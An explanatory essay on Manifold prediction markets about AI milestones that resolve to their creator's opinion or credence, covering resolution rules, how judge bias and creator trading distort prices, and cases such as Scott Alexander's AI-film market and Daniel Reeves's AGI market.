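# Prediction markets on AI milestones that resolve to their creator's opinion

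## How a market can resolve to one person's opinion

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out according to the answer to a question. Suppose a share pays one dollar if a certain candidate wins and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the candidate's chance at about 60%. On most prediction market sites, a central team chooses the questions and tries to settle them by objective rules written beforehand.

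Manifold, which opened in 2022, uses a play-money currency called mana. Any user can post a question, and its creator normally also decides how it resolves. This has made the site a natural place for AI questions that have no clear way to be settled, such as whether some future model deserves the name AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). Many of these markets are opinion-resolved, meaning that the outcome depends, wholly or at the decisive point, on the later judgment of the creator or another named person.

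### One trade, from purchase to payout

Suppose a creator asks, "At the end of 2027, will I think an AI has written a good detective novel?" and the market stands at 40%. Each correct share on Manifold pays one mana (M1), so a YES share costs about M0.40 and a NO share about M0.60. The two prices add up to M1 because a YES share and a NO share together always pay M1.

A trader who thinks the true chance is 60% spends M40 and gets 100 YES shares. If the answer is YES, the trader collects M100, and if it is NO, the trader gets nothing. The trader therefore expects an average profit of 0.6 × 100 − 40 = M20. In practice the trader gets slightly fewer shares, because the purchase pushes the price up. Manifold fills an order first from other users' standing offers and then from an automated market maker, which uses a formula to sell to anyone at a price that rises as they buy.

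When YES shares trade at q, someone who gives YES a probability of p expects to gain p − q on each YES share they buy and q − p on each NO share. Anyone who disagrees with the price can therefore expect to profit from bets that push it toward their own view. The price settles where the upward and downward pushes balance, which is why it is read as a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that, over a long stretch, either the market does at least as well as the best expert or you can get rich by betting whatever the expert says.

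Play money can distort prices a little. In early 2022 Manifold gave the actor Dwayne Johnson an implausibly high 15% chance of winning the US presidential election. Scott Alexander explained in *Mantic Monday*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that users started with only 1,000 mana, Manifold's play currency, and did not want to tie it up for three years to earn 15% by betting against him. Manifold now lends users mana against the positions they hold, which should reduce this problem. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, rejects the common claim that they need real stakes. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) cites an experiment from more than two decades ago as disproof.

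Resolution sets a market's outcome and pays the traders. Closing only stops the trading, and a market can stay closed for months before it resolves. In the detective-novel market, traders aren't paid until the creator gives a verdict. So the p in the sum above is the trader's probability that the creator will say YES, which may not be close to the probability that a good AI detective novel exists.

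### Where the idea came from

At the end of 2021, Alexander gave grants to projects his readers had proposed. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* lists $20,000 for James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen to create a new kind of prediction market. Alexander wrote that if existing markets were "Lawful Good", this was "the Chaotic Evil version", using the moral categories of Dungeons & Dragons. Anyone could submit a question, however subjective. The submitter would decide the answer, which nobody could appeal, and take a small cut of the trading.

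Alexander had no idea how letting creators resolve their own markets would turn out. A creator would have a reason to rule fairly and build a following, but also to do so only for a while and then cheat everyone. He was most fascinated by the possibility of asking questions without strictly objective criteria, such as whether the Democrats' agenda would succeed, with himself as the judge.

Manifold Markets launched publicly on February 9, 2022, according to *Manifold Markets* (2022), its listing on the new-products site Product Hunt. The launch post, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold Markets*, also credits a grant from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In the post, James Grugett, signing for the three founders, argued that creators should be allowed to judge their own markets. He said that when a site requires objective criteria, its users end up betting on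 narrow things that are easy to check. If creators can use their own judgment, people can also bet on questions like "Will I enjoy moving to Miami". Grugett added that putting one person in charge makes resolution much simpler even when the question is fairly objective.

Resolving to an opinion is straightforward for the Miami question, because no one is a better authority on whether a person enjoyed moving there than that person. When the question is whether an AI has reached human level, the creator's opinion stands in for a fact about the AI and could be wrong.

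In one of the first opinion markets on the site, the creator's opinion worked well as a stand-in for the fact. A user called Vivek asked, "Will I believe that 13177 is a prime number", and traders had it at 97% when Alexander looked. The number is prime. Alexander saw the market as a way of gathering information. Someone who can't easily look up an answer creates a market on what they will believe, and people who can work it out have a reason to trade. He was less sure about another user's market on whether they would be convinced that Justin Trudeau is not Fidel Castro's son.

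The founders acknowledged in the launch post that a creator may be dishonest, or may reach a verdict that traders dispute, with no recourse. In an early FAQ, Manifold's answer to what happens when a creator resolves a market incorrectly, or never resolves it, began with "Nothing." Competition was supposed to keep creators honest. Manifold predicted on another early page that traders would flock to creators with good judgment, who at that time earned a commission on the trading in their markets.

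Some years later, Grugett recalled that "literally everyone" the founders told about the scheme thought it was crazy, including partners at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and that only Alexander saw the point. In another comment, Grugett said that the system "largely works", but that not every creator is perfect or acts in good faith. Grugett is not a neutral source, but the site did keep the design.

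### The rules as of April 2026

The basic rule has not changed since the launch. Under Manifold's FAQ as of April 2026, a market's creator resolves it and "is free to use their judgment", though moderators will now overturn a verdict in exceptional circumstances. The company asks creators to set clear criteria in advance and, according to its *Guidance for running a market*, expects them to clarify a question if it proves too vague or later events make its criteria unworkable.

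A creator who thinks the truth lies somewhere between YES and NO may settle the market at a percentage, which is called a partial resolution. Each YES share pays that fraction of one mana. If the detective-novel market resolves at 30%, the trader who paid M40 for 100 YES shares gets M30 back, while someone holding 100 NO shares gets M70. Manifold explained in its early documentation that a YES share and a NO share still add up to one mana. The company recommends a full YES or NO for most yes/no questions and wants a good justification for anything in between.

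An N/A resolution cancels the market and reverses its trades. Our trader would get the M40 back. Someone who had bought at 40% and sold at 55% would lose the profit, which can push an account below zero. Creators could once cancel their own markets. They lost this option in a change announced in May 2024, when Manifold was planning to let users win real money through sweepstakes. In *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), Alexander gave the arrival of real money as the reason for tighter rules, including the N/A ban. Cancellation is a problem with real money because it takes back winnings that a trader may already have withdrawn. By April 2026 nobody could convert mana to cash, but the restriction remained. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market, and Manifold warns creators not to write markets that count on it, so a creator can no longer plan to cancel a market if they can't decide the answer.

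Creators also sometimes abandon their markets, which matters more when the answer depends on their opinion. Manifold tells its moderators to try hard to reach the absent creator of an unclear market, even if that takes a couple of months. If they can't, three moderators may resolve the market if they all agree that the criteria favor one answer, and otherwise they cancel it. This works badly for an opinion market, because the moderators don't know what the creator would have thought. A commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* instead proposed a partial resolution at a fair estimate of the probability that the creator would have said YES.

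### Four forms

Markets that resolve to one person's opinion come in at least four forms, and a trader needs to know which one a market uses, because two markets with the same title can pay out differently.

- **Resolves to my opinion.** On a set date the creator asks whether a claim is true and settles the market YES or NO to match. Vivek's prime number is an example.
- **Resolves to my credence.** On a set date the creator states a probability for the claim, and the market settles at that percentage. An example is "My P(doom) at EOY (resolves to %)", an item in a Manifold market on what 2026 would bring. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe for humanity, and EOY is the end of the year.
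- **Resolves when a named other person agrees.** The market settles YES if someone other than the creator, named in advance, accepts that the claim is true. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, for example, the decision was up to Christiano and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- **Written criteria, with judgment for the gaps.** Rules settle every case they clearly cover, and the creator decides the rest. The creator of Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible*, for example, promises to use their own best criteria where an answer has no clear resolution, after asking for comments or running a poll.

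Opinion and credence markets are the easiest pair to confuse. The creator of the P(doom) item put the figure at 25% on December 27, 2025. If it rises to 35% by the end of 2026, someone who bought 100 YES shares at 25% for M25 will collect M35. If the creator had instead asked "Will I think doom is more likely than not?", the same change of mind would pay YES holders nothing, because 35% is still below 50%. In a credence market, the fair price is the average of the figures the creator might report, weighted by how likely each one is. A price of 25% therefore means that traders expect the creator to report about 25%, not that they see a one-in-four chance of doom.

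The credence form's one advantage over a plain yes/no market is that it can resolve when the underlying question can't. Manifold's guidance for creators gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a question that can never resolve, or could only resolve one way, because nobody would be alive to collect on a YES. A person can still report their credence in that claim every December.

When a market has a named judge, the creator only finds out the judge's opinion and enters it as the result. This keeps the decision away from the person who wrote the question and may be trading on it. However, the judge may never have agreed to the job and may say nothing, and if there are two judges, they may disagree. Unless the rules cover these cases, the creator has to decide.

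Markets that combine written criteria with the creator's judgment for the gaps are the hardest to recognize, because they can look entirely objective. Another item in the same 2026 list is whether US unemployment will reach 10% "due in part to AI". The creator links a source for the question and adds "according to my judgment". A statistical agency can supply the unemployment rate, but no agency publishes how much of it is due to AI. The creator's judgment matters only if unemployment reaches 10%, and the payout then depends entirely on whether the creator thinks AI was part of the cause.

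### Why AI questions end up here

Unlike unemployment, much of what people want to know about AI has no official number. In a 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander listed the questions that matter to him, including whether scaling will get us all the way to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned, and noted that some questions on his list are hard to resolve. There is no agreed test for "misaligned", or for "high-quality", the word on which his own market about AI-made films depends.

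AGI is the worst of these terms because markets use different tests for it. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score proposed by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which averages ten equally weighted areas of mental ability. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* uses its creator's own checklist, which includes expert-level performance in at least five domains and the ability to learn new tasks from minimal instruction. Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* requires only that a major lab credibly announce AGI or that a peer-reviewed publication establish it. A system could pass the checklist but score below 95% on the Hendrycks test, without any lab having announced AGI.

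A creator who picks one of these tests gets a clearer question, but perhaps not the one they wanted to ask. Someone must still judge which experts count for "expert level", or which announcements are credible. The market on AGI after 2027 also has rules that conflict. It resolves YES if AGI is announced after December 31, 2027, and NO if no announcement has come by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without an announcement, the criteria call for NO just as YES first becomes possible, and the creator will have to decide which rule to follow.

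## What the price measures

Traders in the market on AGI after 2027 will be paid only when its creator picks one of the two rules, so they must forecast that choice as well as the arrival of AGI. A critic on the forum LessWrong based a general argument on this point in 2022 and returned to it in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful* (2024).

A trivial Manifold market from 2022 prompted the argument. LessWrong marks Petrov Day, the anniversary of a Soviet officer's decision in 1983 to treat a missile warning as a false alarm, with a button that takes down the site's front page. The market asked what percentage of the day would pass before someone pressed it. A couple of hours into the day, a bug let unauthorized users press the button, and the page went down. The market price was about 20%, so anyone who saw that the page was down had good reason to sell until the price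 reached 10%. The creator then decided that this press didn't count, and the price rose to about 30%. The sellers had been right about the website but were losing money because they had misjudged how the creator would rule. The creator eventually cancelled the market.

The critic's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A trader's profit depends on the verdict, so a trader who wants to profit will try to predict the verdict.
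2. When a question is vague, the facts don't fix the verdict. The judge's own views fill the gap.
3. Traders will therefore study the judge, and the price will carry information about the judge instead of the event.

One of the critic's examples was a market on whether AI would "outcompete best humans in competitive programming" before the end of 2023. The creator hadn't said which contests counted. If Google DeepMind had announced a world-class programming system but never entered it in a contest that outsiders could check, a trader would have needed to know how much the creator trusted DeepMind. The trader could have looked for clues in the creator's past remarks about AlphaZero, the company's game-playing program.

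The first premise is hard to dispute. The second holds only in cases that the rules leave open, so the conclusion is too strong. Most prices contain information about both the event and the judge, and a little algebra shows how much this matters.

### From the price back to the event

Take a milestone that AI either reaches or doesn't, and let p be the probability that it does. Let h be the chance that the creator says YES if AI reaches it, and f the chance that the creator says YES if AI falls short. A YES verdict can come about in two ways: a success that the creator recognizes, with probability hp, or a failure that the creator takes for a success, with probability f(1 − p). Leaving aside the cost of waiting for the payout, the fair price is the sum:

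price = hp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives p = (price − f) / (h − f).

Suppose the market stands at 40%. If the creator would recognize 90% of successes but also say YES to 20% of failures, the implied probability of success, p, is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 29%. If a stricter creator would recognize 70% of successes and say YES to only 5% of failures, p is (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 54%. So the same price can mean that the milestone is unlikely or more likely than not, depending on who is judging.

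Mistaken YES resolutions distort the price most when the milestone is unlikely. Suppose a milestone has a 2% chance of happening, and the creator has a 90% chance of resolving YES if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The fair price is then 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the chance of a mistaken YES. A reader who treated the price as the milestone's probability would think it more than three times as likely as it is.

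### When there is no fact to get right

The formula applies only if there is a fact the creator can get right or wrong. There may be no agreed fact about what counts as a "high-quality film" or "human-level AI", in which case the creator simply decides whether AI is capable enough. The price is the probability that C, the capability of the best AI at the time of judging, is at least as high as T, the threshold the creator applies at that time.

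Traders might score AI-made films from 0 to 100 and expect the 2028 score to follow a bell curve centered on 55, with a standard deviation of 20. Under this same forecast, the fair price is 40% if the creator will require a score of at least 60, 23% if the creator will require 70, and 60% if the creator will settle for 50.

Traders rarely know the threshold exactly, and this uncertainty moves prices toward 50%. If traders are certain the creator will require a 90, the price in this example is 4%. If their estimate of the threshold is also a bell curve, centered on 90 with a standard deviation of 15, the price is 8%.

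The creator's standard can also change before the market resolves. A film that would have astonished the creator when the market opened may look ordinary after several years of better clips. If the standard rises as fast as the films improve, the price can stay flat despite real progress.

### Scott Alexander's film market

Alexander's question about AI-made films is a good test of this because it is one of the largest AI markets on Manifold and almost every important word in it is a matter of judgment. The question, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full...*, requires a "high-quality movie" made "to a prompt", such as "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The result should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film", but it needn't pass a full Turing test (fool people into thinking humans made it) as long as it's "pretty good". The system doesn't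 have to be open to the public if its existence is confirmed.

Traders have argued about nearly all of this. In Manifold comments in May 2025, one asked whether a prompt could be anything that fits in a model's context window (the text it can take in at once), which might be a whole screenplay. Others thought the AI should have to write its own script from a short request. On quality, one trader would accept small visual glitches if the film stayed watchable and coherent, while another wanted something that seemed like a real movie. Someone replied to the second trader that part of the market was predicting how Alexander would resolve it, and linked to a market they had made on that.

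By April 2026 the argument had moved on to coding agents. Someone asked what would happen if Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scripted and edited the film by calling other models. Another trader, rather than Alexander, answered with a sensible test that allows any machinery as long as one person could make one movie with 20 seconds of prompting, or 1,000 movies with 20,000 seconds.

Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that the price had jumped from about 30% to about 40% when OpenAI announced its video generator Sora. He couldn't explain why it had fallen so far in the preceding months. One reader suggested a cause unrelated to AI or Alexander, which was that a trader had left Manifold and sold all their shares. Another reader, who held a large NO position, was counting on "Scott's honest interpretation" of the key phrases.

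On April 3, 2025, shares on Manifold traded at 37% to 39%. The price was 38% on May 24, just after Google released its much-admired Veo 3. By April 18, 2026, weeks after OpenAI said it was closing Sora, it had fallen to 26%. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Alexander's markets, showed it back up at 32% on June 10, 2026, with 4,463 traders and M12.2 million traded in total.

Lowering the quality threshold seems to raise the price by nearly 30 points, judging by another user's market. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality...* requires a film only as good as *The Room*, a famously bad film from 2003. It stood at 68% in September 2024, while Alexander's version stood at about 40% in February 2024 and just under 40% in April 2025. The comparison is rough because the dates don't quite match and the judges differ. The prompt is easier to define than the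 quality. The creator of a third Manifold market on AI-made films capped the prompt at 2,048 characters and ruled out human help with stitching shots together or choosing between them.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had to add its own rules before it could forecast the question. FutureSearch (2026) replaced "early 2028" with January 1, 2028, set a minimum of 90 minutes, and accepted a credible demonstration, a research publication or an announcement by a major lab or studio as confirmation. Under these rules, it called a YES "highly improbable". Some of the gap between that forecast and the market price of 32% could come from the rules rather than from a disagreement about AI. Alexander might judge in March, by which time another model could be out, or accept an 80-minute film. He might also refuse to take a lab's word for a film he hadn't seen.

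A hobbyist's experiment from July 2026 illustrates the cases Alexander may face. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own?* (2026) describes a film of about 108 minutes, adapted from William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard and coordinated eleven other models. The hobbyist typically wrote around 400 lines of corrections after watching a cut, and only 13% of the generated footage made it into the film. The hobbyist called the result a failure but expected the main obstacles to be gone by the end of 2027. This film is long enough but clearly fails on quality. A later one might be pretty good after ten lines of corrections, and Alexander's wording doesn't make clear whether that would still count as a film made "to a prompt".

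### When the payout is a probability

Jacob Pfau, an AI alignment researcher, created the market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* on Manifold. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, submit probabilities instead of placing bets, and the site combines them into a community prediction. Pfau's market would resolve YES if an AI system beat that prediction before 2026. If none did, and no negative result appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the market would instead resolve to Pfau's credence that an existing AI could do it.

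Pfau later specified that the credence would be for the claim that one engineer, given four months, could adapt a pre-2026 AI to beat the community on all of Metaculus's yes/no questions. The measure would be the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. Pfau also promised not to trade.

The price therefore combines the chance that the market settles outright with the opinion traders expect Pfau to report if it doesn't. Suppose traders saw a 10% chance of an outright AI win, a 30% chance of a negative result that settled the market NO, and a 60% chance of neither. If they expected Pfau to report 70% in that last case, the fair price would be 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.70, or 52%. Someone who read that price as the chance of an AI win by the deadline would overestimate it by a factor of about five.

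The price on Manifold was 60% on April 28, 2025, 47% on October 14, and 51% on December 16, about two weeks before the market was due to close. Only 50 people had traded by then. The evidence at the time was close enough for the fallback to matter. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that bots were close to the community in accuracy but behind professional forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander wrote that off-the-shelf models were still approaching the community prediction in May 2026, though specialized forecasting systems could do better.

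Even a market that always resolves to its creator's credence, like the P(doom) item, gives the probability of the underlying claim only if the creator is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. Suppose the creator is overconfident, and only 60% of the claims they call 80% likely come true. Traders who expect the creator to report 80% will push the price to 80%, even if they all think 60% is more accurate.

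Pfau's calibration on this claim would be hard to check, because it concerns what an engineer could do in four months, and perhaps nobody will try. Another user's Manifold market, *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log loss than the Metaculus community*, avoids this problem by requiring a demonstration. Log loss is another measure of forecasting error. The market also bars the AI from seeing the community's forecast, which would make the job much easier. Pfau didn't specify this.

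### A payout in 2200

All of this assumes that traders expect to collect their winnings. That is doubtful for Yudkowsky's Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, which closes in 2200. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the best possible outcome's value and people alive now don't die or suffer some other awful fate. Nobody has a way to measure that percentage. Some of the listed reasons could also be true together, and someone would then have to choose between them.

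A trader who predicts correctly may still get nothing. If AGI goes badly, there may be no one left to pay, and if it goes well, the market could take decades to resolve. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would value M1,000 delivered in 2200 at about M0.20 today, so it makes more sense to trade on what other people will pay next month than on how the market will eventually resolve.

On March 25, 2026, after 559 people had traded, the leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being nice. Yudkowsky's joke answer, at 3%, was that reality is so impressed by a long list of ways things could go well that it makes a good outcome more likely. The serious suggestion that many competing AGIs might keep one another in check, with humanity surviving among them, was at 1.3%. These prices may be a fair guide to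 what the site's users find plausible or funny, but the prospect of a payout does little to correct them.

### How much the judge distorts the price

Defenders have some good replies for markets that will pay out soon. A creator who uses words as most people do will have an h near 1 and an f near 0, so the price will be close to p. Traders can also ask how the creator would rule in a particular case.

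In the discussion of the critic's second post, one commenter thought it fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute. The commenter argued that a trader with positions in 10,000 markets might see 500 resolve strangely, but would win some of those and lose others, so most of the damage would cancel out. The critic asked readers to imagine a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on the head of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked whether a 10% fall in the security's price would mean that Google was in trouble or that Pichai was going bald. The commenter replied that share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the company, and that an observer could find out which it was.

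Averaging helps a trader with thousands of positions, as the commenter says, but not someone who looks up a single price to learn about AI, and a generous judge's errors all point the same way. The 5% figure may also be far too low for AI. Pfau, joining the same discussion, agreed with it for Polymarket, a real-money site, but guessed that 66% of AI questions on Manifold and 33% of those on Metaculus were significantly ambiguous, meaning that the ambiguity would shift a forecast by more than 10%. Most questions about AI benchmarks, for instance, didn't say whether a model could search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. These are the impressions of one experienced trader who has written many such markets.

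Changes in price are more reliable than price levels, provided the judge's standard stays the same. In the formula above, a change in p moves the price by h − f times as much. If the price rises by 10 points, p has risen by about 14 points under the generous creator and about 15 under the strict one. These implied changes are nearly the same, even though the two creators' markets implied probabilities 25 points apart at the same price. The jump after Sora's announcement is therefore better evidence that traders had learned something about AI video than the 40% price was of how likely a good AI film was.

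A price that doesn't move is hard to interpret. When the film market's price barely changed after Veo 3 came out, one trader took this to mean that the market was well calibrated, because the price already reflected such progress. Another objected that the evidence didn't support that conclusion. Traders might equally have decided that Alexander would now expect more.

Comparing copies of a market is a direct way to measure the judge's effect. If two creators post the same question with the same wording and deadline, a lasting difference between the prices should reflect what traders think of the two judges. A Manifold employee answering the critic in 2022 expected to see such differences and didn't mind them. In practice, many traders will treat the copies as identical, and their bets will bring the prices back together. A copy with few traders can also be off by several points for no reason.

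### What accuracy studies can show

The most detailed recent check on Manifold's prices is *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026), by Expertium. Expertium had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 collect every resolved yes/no market except those resolved N/A, then dropped markets that lasted under a week or attracted fewer than three traders. On average, prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, about 6 points too high at the midpoint of its life, and 1 point too high three days before it resolved. Accuracy improved with trading volume only up to about M10,000. For markets that took a year to resolve, the early price predicted the verdict no better than the average rate of YES verdicts did.

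Expertium also calculated a skill score for each of the 100 topic tags with the most markets. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the tag's average rate of YES.

| Manifold tag | Markets | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
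| Nonpredictive | 1,213 | 0.105 | 0.201 | 0.378 |
| Personal | 980 | 0.095 | 0.199 | 0.422 |

These figures are rough. A commenter pointed out that Expertium had selected markets using facts unknowable at the time of the forecast, such as how many traders each market would eventually attract. Expertium agreed, found the problem surprisingly hard to fix, and decided to take the post down.

An older comparison used 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the time both versions were open, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 questions. A Metaculus employee ran the analysis. The questions weren't a random sample, many were about the war in Ukraine, and Metaculus had many more forecasters on them. Because the questions came from Metaculus, where moderators review the wording, the result has little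 bearing on markets about a creator's opinion.

Nobody seems to have scored opinion-resolved markets separately. Markets tagged "personal" or "nonpredictive" are probably the nearest substitute, and they score badly, but that may only be because other people's lives are hard to predict.

Even a study of exactly the right markets would not show how well prices predict AI milestones, because it would compare prices with the creators' verdicts. Take 100 markets run by the generous creator from the earlier example, each on a milestone with a 10% chance of happening. AI reaches 10 of the milestones, and the creator resolves 9 of those markets YES. The creator also resolves YES on 18 of the 90 milestones that AI doesn't reach. If traders know how the creator judges, every market trades at 27%, and 27 of the 100 resolve YES. The prices are perfectly calibrated to the verdicts, even though two-thirds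 of the YES verdicts are wrong.

To detect this, someone has to judge the outcomes again. The creator of a Manifold market on whether Polymarket was the more accurate site ran into this problem while planning a statistical test. A commenter asked about Polymarket's question on whether Donald Trump would create a national Bitcoin reserve in his first 100 days. It was trading at 10% there, although most people on Manifold thought the answer was already YES. The commenter alleged that a coordinated group was keeping the price low by manipulating the process that settles disputes. The creator added a rule to exclude manipulated markets from the test, but applying it requires someone to decide first which verdicts were wrong.

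## Whether the creator can be trusted

Manifold lets creators bet in their own markets and then decide who gets paid. A dishonest creator could give a false verdict for profit. An honest one might still lean toward the answer they bet on, change the criteria after others have traded, or win mana from traders who know less about how the creator thinks.

### What a false verdict is worth

Suppose a creator has bought 1,000 YES shares at 30%, for M300. The shares pay M1,000 if the creator resolves the market YES and nothing if the creator resolves it NO, whatever actually happened. If the market instead resolves to the creator's credence, the shares pay M10 for each percentage point. A creator whose honest credence is 30% can then gain M100 by reporting 40%, and nobody can prove that the report was dishonest.

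These are small sums in real money. Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) put the exchange rate for charitable donations at M100 to the dollar, so M1,000 was worth $10 to a charity.

Daniel Reeves, a Manifold moderator and prolific market creator, described a less obvious fraud in an essay on Manifold. In his example, a creator asks whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. If no aliens come, the creator starts an argument about the wording, suggests that cancelling the market would be fairest, and gets the whole stake back. The restriction on cancelling markets makes this harder.

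Traders' distrust of the creator can move the price even if the creator is honest. Suppose an honest verdict has a 30% chance of being YES, but traders see a 10% chance that the creator will say YES regardless. The fair price is then 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1, or 37%.

According to Manifold's later account, a new user called Quinesweeper created a market in May 2023 on whether another well-recognized statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month, then bought YES. Some traders feared that Quinesweeper would resolve the market YES no matter what. Manifold's staff promised to correct a false resolution, so that traders wouldn't have to allow for fraud in their bets. Quinesweeper knew that the Center for AI Safety was preparing a statement, which came out on May 30. The purchase had looked suspicious because a creator planning fraud would also buy YES.

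The staff could make that promise because anyone could check whether a statement had appeared. They couldn't make the same promise for a market on whether its creator will find an AI-made film impressive.

### Honest bias and private knowledge

Creators can be biased without cheating. In the discussion of Manifold's launch post, a commenter imagined a market on whether Donald Trump would try to hold on to power illegally after losing the 2020 election. The commenter expected a Democratic creator to resolve it YES and a Republican to resolve it NO, and argued that cheating might not be worth worrying about if it added no more error than this. But such bias still makes the price less useful to someone who wants to learn from it. People who write AI markets have often taken public positions on AI, and someone who has predicted for years that AGI will arrive by 2027 has a reason to judge an impressive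 but uneven system generously.

A creator also knows their own standards better than anyone else. In the earlier example of AI-made films, the fair price was 40% if the creator required a score of 60, and 23% if the creator required 70. If traders expect 60 but the creator knows it will be 70, the creator can pay about M0.60 for NO shares worth M0.77 on average. Buying a thousand of them brings an expected profit of about M170, at the expense of the traders on the other side, without the creator having to lie. The purchases also push the price toward the likely verdict, which helps people who only want to know how the market will resolve.

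Manifold permits insider trading but limits its rewards. A market whose outcome only the creator and close friends can know counts toward Manifold's competitive leagues only if the creator doesn't trade in it, gives friends no advantage and says at the start what concrete evidence they will provide. The rule's examples are about eating pizza and going on dates, but it also seems to cover a market on whether its creator will believe that AGI has arrived.

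### Daniel Reeves's AGI market

Reeves ran into several of these problems with his own Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, and was unusually open about them. The market lets people bet on individual years. Reeves wanted a question about human-level AI that wouldn't resolve on a technicality, so he built it around the "drop-in remote worker", a term he took from the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner for an AI that an employer could use in place of a remote employee. He hadn't decided what fraction of remote jobs the AI must be able to do, or how to weigh an AI that was cheaper than a person but slower. In the description, he told people in capital letters not to trade yet and to ask clarifying questions first. He also disclosed that he was betting.

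People traded despite the warnings. Reeves made the warnings bigger and marked the title as a work in progress, but he guessed that traders trusted him to settle on a reasonable definition.

Meanwhile, the criteria changed. An earlier copy of the market on Manifold required the AI to pass a long Turing test against expert judges, as a "necessary but not sufficient condition". One trader objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI. Another thought that even an AI capable of ruling the world would probably fail, because determined judges can always find some giveaway. Reeves changed the answer on whether the AI had to pass the test to "Not necessarily". Traders who had bet on a late year because the test looked hard now held shares in a somewhat different question. In April 2025 Reeves suggested using a Google DeepMind paper that defines several levels of AGI, but left open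 whether the AI would have to be "competent", "expert" or "virtuoso".

One trader sold a small position, explaining that people shouldn't bet on markets that involve judgment calls. Another, called Primer, stayed out and proposed treating the market as a draft, cancelling it once the criteria were ready and replacing it with a finished version, perhaps under a different host. Reeves thought a market certain to be cancelled would be worse, since people could wait until the criteria satisfied them.

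Primer had also asked why Reeves didn't just make the question when he would consider AGI achieved. "It can't just be my judgment -- then I couldn't participate in the betting!" Reeves replied. But he had left the criteria unfinished, so until he completed them, traders were still betting on what he would decide AGI meant, and he was betting alongside them. A market that openly resolved to his opinion would at least have made this clear.

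The market had 40 traders in October 2025. It was still open in June 2026, when Accrue listed 72.

### Should creators trade?

Reeves defended creators betting in their own markets in the comments. He said he creates markets mostly so he can bet in them, so a ban would leave the site with fewer questions. He also said he wouldn't mind if Scott Alexander bet in his own markets, because Alexander wouldn't cheat and would, if anything, lean against his own position for fear of seeming biased. Reeves argued that trust in the creator matters more than whether the creator has a stake, and that a creator who trades but explains their reasoning and hears objections is better than one who abstains and writes vague criteria. He promised to explain his reasoning, hear objections, and hand the final decision to someone else "if needed", but admitted that traders would have to trust him to judge when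 that was.

A creator who leans against their own bets is still biased, and Reeves came close to doing this. The user RemNi created a long series of AGI markets, with deadlines into the 2040s, and then deleted the account. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, Reeves tried to find new criteria for the series while betting heavily on NO. He expected a strict Turing test to be easier for an AI to pass than the remote-worker standard. He joked that his "ironic bias" was therefore to choose the Turing test, so that nobody could accuse him of bias.

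Traders objected to both options. One had bet because they thought the Turing test was a bad criterion. Another argued that even the remote-worker standard was weaker than RemNi's description, which required an AI that learns quickly and from experience. By November 2025 the market had 341 traders and stood at 1.1%, so the choice hardly mattered for the 2026 deadline, though it could matter a great deal for the later ones.

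Creators who bet in their own markets drew sharper criticism in a dispute over a market on how likely Nonlinear, an AI safety nonprofit, was to win a lawsuit if it brought one. The market's creator was betting in it. A commenter who worked for a company that sells financial market information, and whose own trading was restricted as a result, said that anything similar in a real-money market would almost certainly be "grossly illegal". In the commenter's experience, such creators predictably resolved their markets unfairly.

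The creator replied that Manifold encourages creators to take part. The creator had also revised the criteria several times, each time making YES less likely, despite holding YES shares. This is decent evidence of honesty, but the revisions lowered the value of every other YES holder's shares, and none of those holders had agreed to the changes.

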